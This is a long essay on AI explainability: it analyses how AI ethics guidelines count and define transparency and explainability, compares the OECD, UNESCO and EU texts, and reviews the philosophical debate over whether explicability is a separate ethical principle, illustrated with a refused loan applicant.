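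He might instead ask why the lender refused him but approved his sister, who has also missed three payments. If she earns £60,000, her score is 11 per cent, so the answer is her income. If he asks why the same lender approved him last year, when he had the same income and two missed payments, the answer is the third missed payment. All three answers are correct, but each would be a poor reply to the other questions. The neural network's bar chart compares him with the average applicant, which may not be the comparison he had in mind.

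A contrastive question can be easier to answer than a request for all the causes. *Explainable AI* (2017), another paper by Miller and colleagues, points out that the explainer needs to understand only the difference between the two cases. This helps with a black-box system because no one has to describe the entire computation. But someone has to find out which comparison the questioner has in mind. DARPA's questions for users included "Why not something else?", but Gunning's wording does not specify the alternative.

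People also expect explanations to be selective. Miller found that they rarely want every cause and are used to picking out one or two from a very large number. Anyone who explains a neural network has to select too, because almost every weight affects the score. Miller adds that biases influence which causes people choose. If a bank's explanation to the 55-year-old applicant mentioned his credit cards but not his age, it would be selective in an ordinary way, but it would leave out the cause that mattered most to him.

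Miller's review found that people respond better to causes than to probabilities. An applicant who learns that people with three missed payments default more often is likely to want to know why. The published formula can show exactly how his missed payments caused the refusal, but not whether missed payments cause default or merely accompany it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues emphasise that a model learns only correlations from its data. If he missed the payments while he was in hospital and has since returned to work, his objection is about whether missed payments cause default, and no explanation of the formula will answer it.

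Finally, explanation is social: in a conversation, the person explaining takes account of what the listener already believes. MYCIN often misread a doctor's short question because it lacked information about what the doctor believed. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could both answer a person's questions and ask its own. Chatbots now do so routinely, and one could ask the applicant whether he was comparing himself with his sister or with his own position last year. His reply would make the chatbot's answer more relevant, but would not show that the answer gave the actual reasons for the decision.

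Miller's evidence comes mainly from people explaining things to other people. He expects it to carry over to AI because people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so look for explanations in familiar terms. This is plausible, but researchers still need to test it on particular systems and audiences. It also applies more to some audiences than others. A borrower may be satisfied with one cause, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs to see the causes that an everyday explanation would leave out.

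## Is explainability the most prominent principle in AI ethics guidelines?

Many organisations have endorsed explainability in their AI ethics guidelines, although researchers disagree about what an explainable model is. Several research teams have collected these guidelines and counted how many include each principle. In two of the biggest counts, covering 84 and 200 documents, the most common category combines explainability with transparency, the wider principle of disclosure about an AI system. Two other teams counted explainability separately and found it in about half of the guidelines or countries they examined. Several other principles were more common.

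### The wave of guidelines in 2017 and 2018

AI ethics guidelines were rare until the middle of the last decade. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 84 of them and gave dates for 76. Four appeared before 2016, six in 2016, 24 in 2017, 36 in 2018 and six in the first four months of 2019, when the search ended. Five appeared within ten days in June 2018, from Singapore's data protection commission, Google, an Indian government policy body, the leaders of the G7 and the American Medical Association.

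Jessica Fjeld led a similar study at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In the Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalls that in early 2018 she seemed to hear about "a new set of AI principles every other day". She saw the same vocabulary recurring but could not tell how similar the documents really were, so she wanted a way to compare them. Several other researchers had the same idea at about the same time.

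Companies issued 19 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found, and government agencies issued 18. The rest came mainly from universities and research institutes, intergovernmental bodies, charities and professional associations. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, argued that companies publish guidelines partly to persuade legislators that the industry can govern itself and that binding laws are unnecessary. If so, counting how often a principle appears partly measures which principles organisations want the public to see them endorse.

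### The counts that put transparency first

No database of AI ethics guidelines existed, so Jobin and colleagues built their own collection. They took 27 documents from four web pages that listed guidelines. They then entered six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", into Google and checked up to 200 results for each, which produced another 28. They found 17 more through references in those documents, and another 12 while monitoring new publications up to April 2019.

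One researcher read the documents and attached 3,457 labels to relevant passages. Two researchers then grouped the 1,180 labels that concerned ethical principles into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 (87 per cent), followed by justice and fairness in 68 (81 per cent). Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility each appeared in 60, and privacy in 47.

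The transparency category combined eight labels: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing". A guideline could qualify by asking lenders to give reasons for each refusal, or just by asking them to disclose what data they use. The documents in this category proposed disclosing source code, the limits of a system, investments in AI and who is responsible for it, among other things. The team called this category "Transparency & Explainability" in their supplementary tables but shortened the name to "Transparency" in the main table.

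The count does not show how many of the 73 documents called for explanations. For explainability alone to rank above justice and fairness, at least 69 of them would need to have done so. That would be a demanding test for one narrow idea, because the justice category is also broad and includes bias, diversity, equal access and the right to challenge a decision.

*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2022) reviewed 200 documents and sorted their contents into 17 principles. The most common was a combined category of transparency, explainability and auditability. Reliability, which ranked lower, appeared in 78 per cent of the documents, so the combined category appeared in at least that share. Auditability means that someone can inspect a system and check how it has behaved. A guideline that gave inspectors access to a bank's records would count under this category even if it gave borrowers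 no right to an explanation.

These two counts are good evidence that people who write guidelines want AI systems to be open in some way, but weaker evidence that they want explainability, because neither count separates requests for reasons from requests for information in general.

### The counts that do not

Fjeld's *Principled Artificial Intelligence* used an equally broad category but ranked the principles differently. It found transparency and explainability in 94 per cent of its 36 documents, behind fairness, privacy and accountability. That is 34 documents, so each of the three leading principles appeared in at most two more. A slightly different choice of documents could have changed the order.

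Hagendorff compared 21 guidelines and gave explainability its own row. He looked for documents no more than five years old that tried to cover AI ethics as a whole. He excluded most documents about a single country, but kept guidelines from the European Commission's expert group, the Obama administration and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence because he regarded the EU, the United States and China as the three AI superpowers. He also excluded most company policies, but kept well-known ones from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and IBM.

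A principle counted only if the guideline discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, except when the whole document consisted of brief mentions. By this standard, accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 guidelines (81 per cent). Transparency, safety and the common good each appeared in 15, human oversight in 12, and explainability in 10.

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, compared countries instead of documents. They inspected more than 350 reports and websites and selected 100, published between 2016 and 2022. They searched these for keywords, counting any word containing "transparen" towards transparency and any containing "explainab" towards explainability. They found 521 occurrences of 33 keywords in what they describe as 29 countries, although their list has separate entries for Amsterdam and the Netherlands.

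Transparency was the most common principle in both Europe and Asia, appearing in 13 of the 14 European entries and all eight Asian ones. Explainability appeared in half of the entries from each region, seven in Europe and four in Asia. It ranked behind transparency, security and accountability in both regions, and also behind fairness and responsibility in Europe and safety and privacy in Asia.

Keyword searches are quick and easy to repeat, but this one probably underestimated support for explainability. It would miss a guideline that asks for "understandable" decisions or "meaningful reasons", while almost any reference to openness probably includes "transparency". Hagendorff read for meaning rather than particular words, and his share for explainability, 48 per cent, is reassuringly close to the keyword search's result.

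| Study | Sample | Category | Found in | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 documents | Transparency, including explainability | 73 (87%) | 1st |
| *Worldwide AI Ethics* | 200 documents | Transparency, explainability and auditability | At least 78% | 1st |
| *Principled Artificial Intelligence* | 36 documents | Transparency and explainability | 34 (94%) | 4th |
| Hagendorff | 21 documents | Transparency | 15 (71%) | Joint 4th |
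| Hagendorff | 21 documents | Explainability | 10 (48%) | Joint 8th |
| Tidjon and Khomh | 14 European entries | Transparency | 13 (93%) | 1st |
| Tidjon and Khomh | 14 European entries | Explainability | 7 (50%) | Joint 6th |
| Tidjon and Khomh | 8 Asian entries | Transparency | 8 (100%) | 1st |
| Tidjon and Khomh | 8 Asian entries | Explainability | 4 (50%) | Joint 6th |

### How the categories decide the winner

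The studies used different sets of guidelines, but at least 18 of Hagendorff's 21 are also among the 84 that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. Much of the difference in their rankings must therefore come from how the researchers coded the documents. Hagendorff published a grid showing which guideline covered which principle, so anyone can regroup his categories without rereading the guidelines.

In the original grid, accountability, privacy and fairness lead with 17 guidelines each, while transparency has 15 and explainability 10. Seven guidelines cover both transparency and explainability. Eight cover only transparency, and three cover only explainability: AI4People (a European ethics framework), the principles of the Information Technology Industry Council and IBM's guide for designers. Merging the two categories would alone be enough to put the combined category first, with 18 guidelines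 (7 + 8 + 3).

Merging only these two categories would be inconsistent. Jobin and colleagues counted inclusion as part of justice and fairness, whereas Hagendorff grouped it with solidarity and social cohesion. Adding that group to fairness brings in DeepMind's guideline and raises the total for fairness from 17 to 18, the same as for the merged transparency category.

The classification of auditing can break the tie in either direction, and reasonable people could defend either choice. Hagendorff put auditing in a category with human oversight and control. Merging that category with accountability seems natural when the purpose of an audit is to establish who is at fault, and it would raise accountability to 20 of the 21 guidelines, putting it first. But *Worldwide AI Ethics* put auditability with transparency. Merging Hagendorff's whole oversight category with transparency instead would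 raise transparency to 20 and put it first.

The count also depends on how much a guideline must say about explainability before researchers include it. Tidjon and Khomh list "transparency and explainability" as one of the five AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Hagendorff's grid marks the OECD principles as covering transparency but not explainability. He may have decided that the text did not discuss explainability fully enough, or treated the joint heading as mainly about transparency. Accepting the heading would have raised his count for explainability from 10 guidelines to 11.

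The OECD's wording also supports merging transparency and explainability. The Global Partnership on AI, an international association of governments, companies and researchers, uses the same joint heading, and the G20 based its principles on the OECD's. If these guidelines present the two as a single principle, researchers who do the same are following their sources. The two ideas also overlap in practice, since explaining a decision discloses something about the system that made it.

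The argument against merging transparency and explainability is that an organisation can fulfil one without the other. A lender that is transparent in the ISO/IEC sense may still refuse to tell applicants why it turned them down. A merged count does not show which guidelines would require the lender to give them a reason.

Jobin and colleagues counted transparency and explainability together, but Hagendorff's proportions allow a rough estimate for explainability alone. In his sample, 10 of the 18 guidelines that covered either transparency or explainability covered explainability. If the same proportion applied to the 73 documents in the merged count, about 41 would call for explainability, level with beneficence (doing good) and behind privacy. The estimate could be wrong by a wide margin, because Hagendorff required more discussion before he counted a principle. Still, it suggests that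 explainability could be common without being close to first place.

These counts show at most that transparency, broadly defined to include explainability, is among the most common principles in AI ethics guidelines and ranks first in the two counts that cover the most documents. Explainability is also common under its own name, but it does not rank first in either of the studies in the table that list it separately. Citing Jobin and colleagues as proof that explainability is the most common principle therefore overstates what their count shows.

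### Governments, companies and charities

The ranking also depends on who wrote the guidelines. In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, 89.5 per cent of government documents included the combined transparency category. The most frequently mentioned principle was reliability in company documents and fairness in those from non-governmental organisations.

Hagendorff's grid shows a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. Of the eight guidelines he classified as coming from science, seven covered transparency and five covered explainability. Of the eight from industry, four covered transparency, three covered explainability and six covered safety. With groups this small, one guideline changes a share by 12.5 percentage points. The classification is also debatable, because Hagendorff counted two documents from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) as industrial, while Jobin and colleagues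 treated the IEEE as a professional association.

The pattern may arise because each kind of organisation emphasises what it is best placed to offer or demand. A company can make its product more reliable and advertise the result, but explanations may reveal trade secrets or help a customer to challenge a decision. Governments have to account for their decisions to citizens and courts. Charities that campaign against discrimination have an obvious reason to put fairness first. Counting mentions does not reveal these motives, and an organisation may have several at once.

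Organisations that call for transparency can propose different ways to achieve it. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. An audit gives an outsider power over the company, whereas a technical tool can remain under the company's control. Two guidelines may therefore both count as supporting transparency even though they differ on who should be able to look inside the system.

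Hagendorff observed that the most frequent principles tend to be those for which engineers have developed, or could develop, a technical fix. Engineers can measure bias in a data set, add mathematical protections for privacy and build tools that generate explanations. It is much harder to write software that promotes solidarity or reduces the hidden labour behind AI, and few guidelines mention hidden labour. This plausibly explains why accountability, fairness and privacy appear so often, but not why explainability, the subject of a whole field of technical research, appears in fewer than half of the guidelines he reviewed.

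He also linked the pattern to the gender of the people who wrote the guidelines. Women made up 37 per cent of the named authors, or 31 per cent without the three reports of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation led by women. Drawing on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, he suggested that male authors favour a calculating ethics of justice over an ethics of care. The evidence for this is thin. His grid gives the number of men and women for only ten of the 21 documents, and all three AI Now reports cover both transparency and fairness. Those reports may well discuss these subjects differently, as he argued, but his count does not show it.

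Jobin and colleagues suggested that transparency may be so common because it helps people put other principles into practice. Someone who wants to prevent discrimination, protect privacy or assign blame for an accident needs information about the system, so guidelines with different aims can all include transparency. If so, its frequency does not necessarily mean that the guidelines' writers value transparency for its own sake.

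### From outside the top ten to first place

According to *Worldwide AI Ethics*, transparency was outside the ten most common principles in 2014 but ranked first by 2018. The rise fits the history of the field. In 2016, ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS and DARPA announced its explainable AI research programme, so people who wrote guidelines in 2018 had a well-known example of an opaque system and a name for the proposed remedy.

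The ranking for 2014 is much less certain than the one for 2018 because there were so few guidelines. Jobin and colleagues found only one document from that year, a French report on the ethics of robotics research. With so few documents, the subject one committee happened to be studying can decide the order. The figures are therefore better evidence that transparency ranked first in 2018 than that it rose by a particular number of places.

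Later guidelines were also not independent of earlier ones, so some of the apparent agreement may result from copying. Anyone writing a guideline in 2018 could read dozens of existing documents, and the G20 openly drew on the OECD's text. An organisation that copies a principle has still chosen to adopt it, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than if each organisation had reached the same view separately.

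### Whose guidelines, and how much weight?

All of these collections overrepresent rich countries. In Jobin and colleagues' list, 20 documents came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, 40 per cent of the total. China and the countries of Africa and South America had no documents of their own. The researchers could read English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and searched with English phrases, so they would have missed guidelines in Chinese, Spanish or Portuguese unless a translation existed. They warned that richer countries were shaping the debate more than others, to the detriment of local knowledge and cultural pluralism.

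Tidjon and Khomh looked for documents from every inhabited continent, but their sample was uneven. The United States supplied 167 of the 521 keyword occurrences, South America 14, and Africa six. The African occurrences all came from one South African institute, Research ICT Africa. Its recommendations included defining African values for AI, protecting individual and collective privacy, and building partnerships based on community. They did not name transparency or explainability as principles.

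Chile's four principles did not include transparency either. They concerned well-being and human rights, sustainable development, inclusion, and the global and changing nature of AI. Colombia included transparency but not explainability. Three countries are far too few to establish a regional pattern, but they show why the gap in the larger collections matters: transparency might rank lower in a sample with more guidelines from Africa and South America.

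Counting several documents from the same organisation also distorts the results. Hagendorff's 21 guidelines include three annual reports from AI Now and two versions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, so two organisations account for five of them. Jobin and colleagues also included three AI Now reports and two versions of the IEEE document. This is reasonable for describing everything that organisations published, but less suitable for measuring how many organisations support a principle.

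Even with a perfect sample, counting mentions would show only how often guidelines mention a principle, not how important their writers think it is. Microsoft's principles in Hagendorff's sample were 75 words long and listed transparency as one of six items. The first full edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* had 108,092 words, and transparency was one of its 18 subjects. Each document could add one to the total for transparency, which would treat them as equal support. A long document also has far more opportunities to mention any given principle.

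A mention may also come from a guideline that is partly sceptical. Jobin and colleagues cite *Digital Decisions*, by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, among the documents that deal with transparency. In their discussion of trust, they say the same document proposes that AI should meet public expectations instead of having to be understandable. The total of 73 does not show that it includes this view.

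Few guidelines state what should happen when principles conflict. Jobin and colleagues concluded that it was unclear which principles should take priority, who should enforce them and how organisations could comply. A guideline that lists both safety and transparency adds one to the count for each, but does not tell a hospital whether to prefer a more accurate model or one that is easier to understand. Researchers could better judge a principle's importance by recording whether guidelines put it first in a conflict, or whether they use "must" or "should", but the counts in these studies don't include this information.

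Hagendorff argued that the guidelines most often do not influence the decisions of people who develop AI, because they have few means of enforcement beyond damage to an organisation's reputation or restrictions on professional membership. If he is right, a principle could appear in every guideline and still make little difference to someone whose loan application a bank has rejected.

The counts are also becoming outdated. Most of the 200 documents in *Worldwide AI Ethics* date from 2017 to 2019, and Tidjon and Khomh's collection ends in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Writers of these guidelines were mostly thinking of systems that score, sort or recognise things. Guidelines for generative AI, which produces text and images, may put more emphasis on telling people they are dealing with a machine or on labelling its output. A category that merges transparency with explainability would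 include both measures, so its total could rise even if fewer guidelines covered explanations of decisions.

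## What do the guidelines ask for, and is explainability an ethical principle in its own right?

Counting the guidelines that mention explainability does not show what each would require of a lender that refuses someone a loan. Four texts have had wide influence, though compliance with all of them is voluntary. Luciano Floridi and colleagues published the AI4People framework in 2018, and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI followed with *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Two intergovernmental bodies produced the others. The OECD last revised its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in May 2024, and UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021.

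| Text | Who should explain | To whom | When | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4People | Left open | Individuals | When a system makes socially significant decisions, especially if the result is unwelcome | Rules may differ between industries |
| EU expert group | Organisations that develop or use the system | People it affects, directly or indirectly | When it has a significant impact on their lives | If no explanation is possible, other safeguards can take its place |
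| OECD | Anyone with an active role in building or running the system | People its output affects | Where an explanation is "feasible and useful" | What suits the context and the state of the art |
| UNESCO | Companies and public bodies | People subject to a decision | On request if AI informed the decision, and automatically if the effects are serious or lasting | A balance with principles such as privacy, safety and security |

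### Explicability as a fifth principle

Floridi and colleagues started from medical ethics. In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed four principles for doctors and medical researchers: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for people's autonomy, and justice. Floridi's team compared these with six sets of AI guidelines, which contained almost 50 principles between them, and found that the four covered most of their content. The rest concerned intelligibility, or how an AI system works, and accountability, or who is responsible for the way it works. The team combined these into a fifth principle, explicability, which Floridi and Josh Cowls developed in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019).

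Explicability differs from the other four principles because it is meant to make them achievable. People need to know how a system works to tell whether it is doing harm, and who is responsible to get the harm put right. AI4People recommended that individuals should be able to get a factual, direct and clear explanation of how a decision was made. It did not settle whether a borrower who is refused a loan should get this explanation from the bank or from the company that supplied the bank's software.

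The EU expert group adopted the term but kept only four principles, leaving out beneficence. It also listed seven requirements for putting the principles into practice. One of them, transparency, covers "the data, the system and the business models", in a passage quoted in *Transparency*, a guidance page from the EU-funded project PANELFIT. The group wanted people to be able to demand a timely explanation suited to their expertise. A lender would also have to say why it uses a model at all and how much the model's output influences its staff.

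The group accepted that people cannot always explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases, it suggested keeping records so others can trace what happened, submitting to audits, and being open about what the system can and cannot do. A lender using a neural network it cannot explain could therefore follow the guidelines by taking these steps, even though a rejected applicant might never learn the reason for the decision.

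### What the OECD changed in 2024

The OECD's principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, applies to "AI actors", which include both the supplier of a model and the lender that uses it. These actors should, "where feasible and useful", give people plain information about the data and the "factors, processes and/or logic" behind an output, so that people can understand the output. Under a separate clause, they should also provide information that enables people to challenge an output that has adversely affected them.

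The 2019 version had no such qualification on explanations. It said that someone harmed by a decision should be able to challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. In the revised text, this information is meant to help people understand the output, and the text no longer specifies what they should receive to challenge it. The OECD describes the change as a clarification of what AI actors should provide, and it partly is, since the new text adds data sources and covers content from generative AI. But it also lets a lender argue that explaining its network is not feasible. Because of the "and/or", a lender that read the clause literally could even list only its data sources.

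The OECD explains its caution in a commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. Restricting a model to a few variables that people can follow may make it less accurate, explanations may compromise privacy or security, and the cost may fall hardest on small firms. The OECD does not generally expect companies to disclose source code or proprietary data, partly because these may be trade secrets. It suggests that an explanation could give the main factors in a decision, the decisive factors, or the reason a similar-looking case had a different outcome. An applicant who wants to know why a lender approved his sister but not him needs the last of these, which the OECD asks AI actors only to consider providing.

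### Higher stakes, stronger duties

UNESCO asks for more as decisions become more serious. Whenever AI informs a decision, people should know about it and be able to request an explanation from the company or public body. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should also have access to the reasons and be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can correct the decision. If the effects are not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk, people should receive a meaningful explanation with the decision, without having to ask. A refused mortgage could well meet this last condition.

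UNESCO and the OECD differ most clearly on secrecy. UNESCO says that transparency may require the owner of a system that seriously threatens human rights to share code or data. It lists privacy, safety and security, but not trade secrets, as examples of principles that can limit explanations. If both texts had existed when Eric Loomis challenged his COMPAS score, he could have cited UNESCO's to argue for disclosing the formula, and Northpointe could have cited the OECD's commentary to argue for keeping it secret.

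UNESCO also demands more of the technology. Its definition of explainability includes how understandable "each algorithmic building block" is and how it contributes to the outcome, and it wants developers to ensure that their algorithms are explainable. Nobody can currently meet this standard in full for a large neural network, which has too many units to describe individually. The same text makes the level of explainability depend on context, so its drafters probably did not intend to rule out such networks. They left each government to decide how much to relax the standard.

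Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* compares AI rules around the world. It finds that governments share two concerns, AI that passes for human and AI whose reasoning is hidden, but choose different requirements to address them.

### When the same words imply different duties

Guidelines that sound alike can still entitle people to different things. The review *Worldwide AI Ethics* compares ARCC, a framework from the Chinese technology company Tencent, with a guide to responsible AI from the consultancy PwC. ARCC calls for audits, for explanations "when appropriate" and for individuals' "right to know". PwC's guide says that people "must be enabled to look under the hood" and should receive explanations suited to their role, whether they are regulators, data scientists, business sponsors or consumers. The review concludes that ARCC implies a duty to explain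 and a right to know, while PwC's guide contains neither, but that only PwC's guide asks for explanations that each audience can use.

A borrower who was refused a loan could use ARCC to claim information about the system's purpose, function and limits, but it might be too technical for him. PwC's guide would give him an explanation he could understand, but to earn his trust, not because he was entitled to it. The contrast is less sharp than the review suggests, because PwC's phrase "must be enabled" also sounds like a duty, and its guide covers "each decision", while ARCC allows exceptions. Neither text specifies who must give the explanation. Tieto, a Nordic software company, went further and wanted its systems to explain themselves, which *Worldwide AI Ethics* reads as shifting some responsibility from people to the software.

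National guidelines vary in a similar way. *A Scoping Review of Transparency and Explainability in AI Ethics Guidelines* (Hooper and Lunn, 2024) compares the passages on these two subjects in one document from each of ten leading countries in AI. Israel's policy warns that broad requirements could be technically complex and "financially onerous", and might hold back innovation. The British framework recommends that explanations suit their audience and that a diverse team, including end users, scrutinise them. China's principles call for continual improvement so that systems become easier to trace and audit, which would help inspectors more than people affected by a system's decisions, such as borrowers.

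These examples are more useful than the study's general conclusions, because the evidence for those conclusions is slight. The ten passages come to about 1,800 words, and one country supplied a third of them. Hooper and Lunn used the first suitable English document Google returned for each country. One passage they quote appears to come from the guidelines of Bayerischer Rundfunk, a regional German broadcaster, rather than from the German government.

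Part of the trouble is that "explain" can mean many things. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, teaching material from the UK's national institute for data science and AI, lists six kinds of explanation:

- **Rationale:** why the system reached this result.
- **Responsibility:** who built and runs it, and whom to ask for a human review.
- **Data:** what information went into the decision and into training the model.
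- **Fairness:** what the developers did about bias, and how the system treated similar people.
- **Safety and performance:** how accurate, reliable and secure it is.
- **Impact:** how its use may affect the individual and society.

Explainable AI research mostly deals with the rationale. An organisation could give the other explanations largely from its own paperwork, even for a network that nobody understands. The Alan Turing Institute also separates explanations of an outcome from explanations of the process behind it, such as how a team chose its data and tested for bias. A lender that describes its careful testing has explained its process, but it has not answered an applicant who asked about his own case.

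In March 2026, the charity Privacy International published detailed recommendations for companies that manage workers by algorithm, especially gig-economy platforms such as those that employ drivers. *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* calls for a public register, in everyday language, of every algorithm that influences who gets work, how much they earn and whether they keep their jobs. The company should state each algorithm's purpose, why it preferred an algorithm to the alternatives, what data it trained the algorithm on, and whether the output is advice or a decision.

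The register should also show how much each input counts, as an exact weighting or a rating of high, medium or low. If an input is a score from another algorithm, such as a driver's risk of fraud, the company should disclose what the score is based on. If the company cannot describe an input in terms people can understand, it should say so, explain how it built and monitors the system, and if necessary publish examples of similar cases with different results. A person should always check the decisions or be able to review them.

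Loomis would have wanted this kind of information, since the court told him what data COMPAS had about him but not how much each answer counted. Unlike the four international texts, Privacy International would make it available before anything goes wrong, including to people who are only applying for work. It also wants unions to have access, in confidence if necessary, so that workers can bargain collectively over the rules. These are a campaigning group's demands, and companies will object that workers could exploit published weightings. Publishing each weighting only as high, medium or low would reduce this risk but make slightly unfair weightings harder to spot.

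### A principle, or a means to other ends?

Critics see a contradiction in calling explicability a principle when its purpose is to serve other principles. Whether it is a principle in its own right matters in practice. Suppose a lender can show through audits and long testing that its neural network is accurate and treats applicants fairly. The lender may have nothing more to do if explanations are valuable only as a means to accuracy and fairness. But if explicability is a principle in its own right, the lender still owes applicants an explanation unless it has a good reason to withhold one.

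In *Should Explainability Be a Fifth Ethical Principle in AI Ethics?*, João Cortese and colleagues (2022) treat explanations as a means. They define an ethical principle as a general norm about final ends, or things worth pursuing for their own sake. People want explanations to avoid harm, uncover discrimination or make up their own minds. Because explicability always depends on such an aim, Cortese and colleagues class it as an epistemic requirement, something people have to know before they can apply the actual principles.

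In medicine, Ursin and colleagues (2021) examined seven statements on AI from radiologists' associations and similarly concluded that the four established principles are enough and that explicability adds a safety protocol for a new technology. They distinguish transparency, which at a minimum is a duty not to hide information, from explainability, a duty to make sure the patient understands it. Doctors already have this more demanding duty. Respect for autonomy calls for explanations because a patient who does not understand a diagnosis cannot give informed consent. Non-maleficence does too, because a doctor who understands a system's reasoning is better able to catch its mistakes.

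The argument is convincing for hospitals, but it relies on the need for a patient's informed consent, and few other settings have such a requirement. A bank can refuse a borrower and a court can sentence a defendant without their consent. Anyone who wants to do without a separate principle in these settings has to show that autonomy or justice requires explanations there too, which may be possible but does not follow from the medical case.

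Defenders of explicability question Cortese's definition of a principle. Beauchamp and Childress originally presented their four principles as mid-level, between abstract moral theories and rules for particular cases. They had authority because people with different theories could all accept them. Defenders say explicability meets the same standard, because under any plausible theory it would be wrong for a doctor to rely on a tool she knew she could not understand. It also would not be the first principle about other principles. In 2005 the philosopher Joseph DeMarco proposed adding a "mutuality principle" to medical ethics, under which people should look for ways to satisfy all the principles at once before they sacrifice one to another.

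This reply shows that a principle can play a supporting role, but its reasoning may count too many things as principles. People with very different moral theories would also agree that hospitals should keep accurate records, and without records nobody could check for harm or injustice. Yet few would call record-keeping a fifth principle of medical ethics. Beauchamp and Childress later grounded their principles in a morality that all reasonable people share, and a technical demand about software seems more out of place there.

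Others have complained that one extra principle is too few. Michele Loi and colleagues (2020) preferred three: control, transparency and accountability. They have a point, because the two halves of explicability, intelligibility and accountability, don't always occur together. In the Loomis case, Judge Scott Horne was clearly accountable for the sentence, but he could not have said how COMPAS arrived at the scores he cited.

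### Does the decision need explaining, or the system?

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), Scott Robbins raised a different objection, arguing that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on whether a person or a machine made it. People expect reasons for a refused loan whether the decision came from a loan officer or a neural network, but they don't expect either to explain how it sorted the mail. Requiring all AI to be explicable would burden harmless uses and could deprive people of useful systems.

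This criticism applies only partly to the international texts. The EU expert group and UNESCO both make explanations to individuals depend on how much a decision affects them, which is roughly what Robbins recommends. His objection does apply to UNESCO's general call for developers to make their algorithms explainable, because it also covers algorithms that sort post.

The "catch" in Robbins's title is that explicability would be achievable only where machine learning is unnecessary. He argued that a person can use an explanation to accept or overrule a decision only if they know which reasons would be acceptable. But if a bank already knew all the acceptable reasons for refusing a loan, it could write them down as rules and would not need an opaque learned model.

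This conclusion is too strong. A bank may know that income and missed payments are legitimate grounds and still need past data to find out how much each should count. People can also recognise a bad reason without having a full list of good ones. For example, the pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. A doctor would have seen at once that this was dangerous, but no one had thought to forbid it in advance. Robbins's argument does show that an explanation has little value to a reader who doesn't know what a good reason would be.

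### Can proven accuracy take the place of an explanation?

Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argued that doctors have never insisted on explanations of how treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence that these treatments worked justified their use, whereas plausible theories about mechanisms have often led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore argued that hospitals should judge AI by carefully testing its accuracy and reliability for a specific purpose.

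By contrast, the French radiologists' statement that Ursin and colleagues reviewed says that doctors must not use an algorithm's result, even as a second opinion, if they cannot explain it to the patient. A similar rule for drugs would have kept aspirin from patients for decades. The radiologists' rule could also lead to deaths if the best system for detecting tumours were opaque.

London's position depends heavily on the quality of the tests. The pneumonia model did well on past records but would have been dangerous in use, because the asthma patients in those records had received extra care. London would answer that predicting deaths and deciding whom to admit are different purposes, and that a hospital must test the model for the purpose it intends. This is right, but a trial might have uncovered the fault only after patients were harmed, and a readable model would have revealed it beforehand.

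His argument is also harder to apply outside medicine. A hospital can usually find out whether a diagnosis was correct, but a lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether he would have repaid, so it cannot tell how many of its refusals were mistakes. In addition, patients and doctors want the same thing from a diagnosis, while a borrower and a bank may disagree about which grounds for refusal are fair. Measuring accuracy cannot settle that disagreement, because the bank that counted a man's age against him might have predicted defaults very well.

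### What people need in order to plan and respond

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that people subject to the decisions of powerful institutions need explanations because they have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests and act on them. For this they need to know the rules in advance, so that they can plan, and the grounds of a decision afterwards, so that they can object or hold someone responsible. For example, an applicant who knows that each missed payment adds 4 points to his risk score can decide which bill to pay first, whereas he would have to guess if the score came from an unexplained network.

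This argument holds even if the network is accurate and fair, which makes it a good answer to London outside medicine. It also shows why explanations matter more from a bank, an employer or a court than from a film recommendation service, which people can ignore. It is less clear that the argument makes explicability a principle in its own right. Cortese and colleagues could accept Vredenburgh's whole argument and reply that it shows what autonomy requires. Even if they are right, the applicant can still have a strong claim to an explanation. It then matters less whether guidelines list explicability separately than whether they treat the claim as a right or, like the OECD's revised text, as something to grant where feasible.

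Vredenburgh's reasoning also bears on the form explanations should take. People cannot plan around a reason they learn only after a refusal, so a public register like the one Privacy International wants would be more useful for planning. Loomis could not change his past, so the value of an explanation to him would have been that it let him object.

### The double-standard objection

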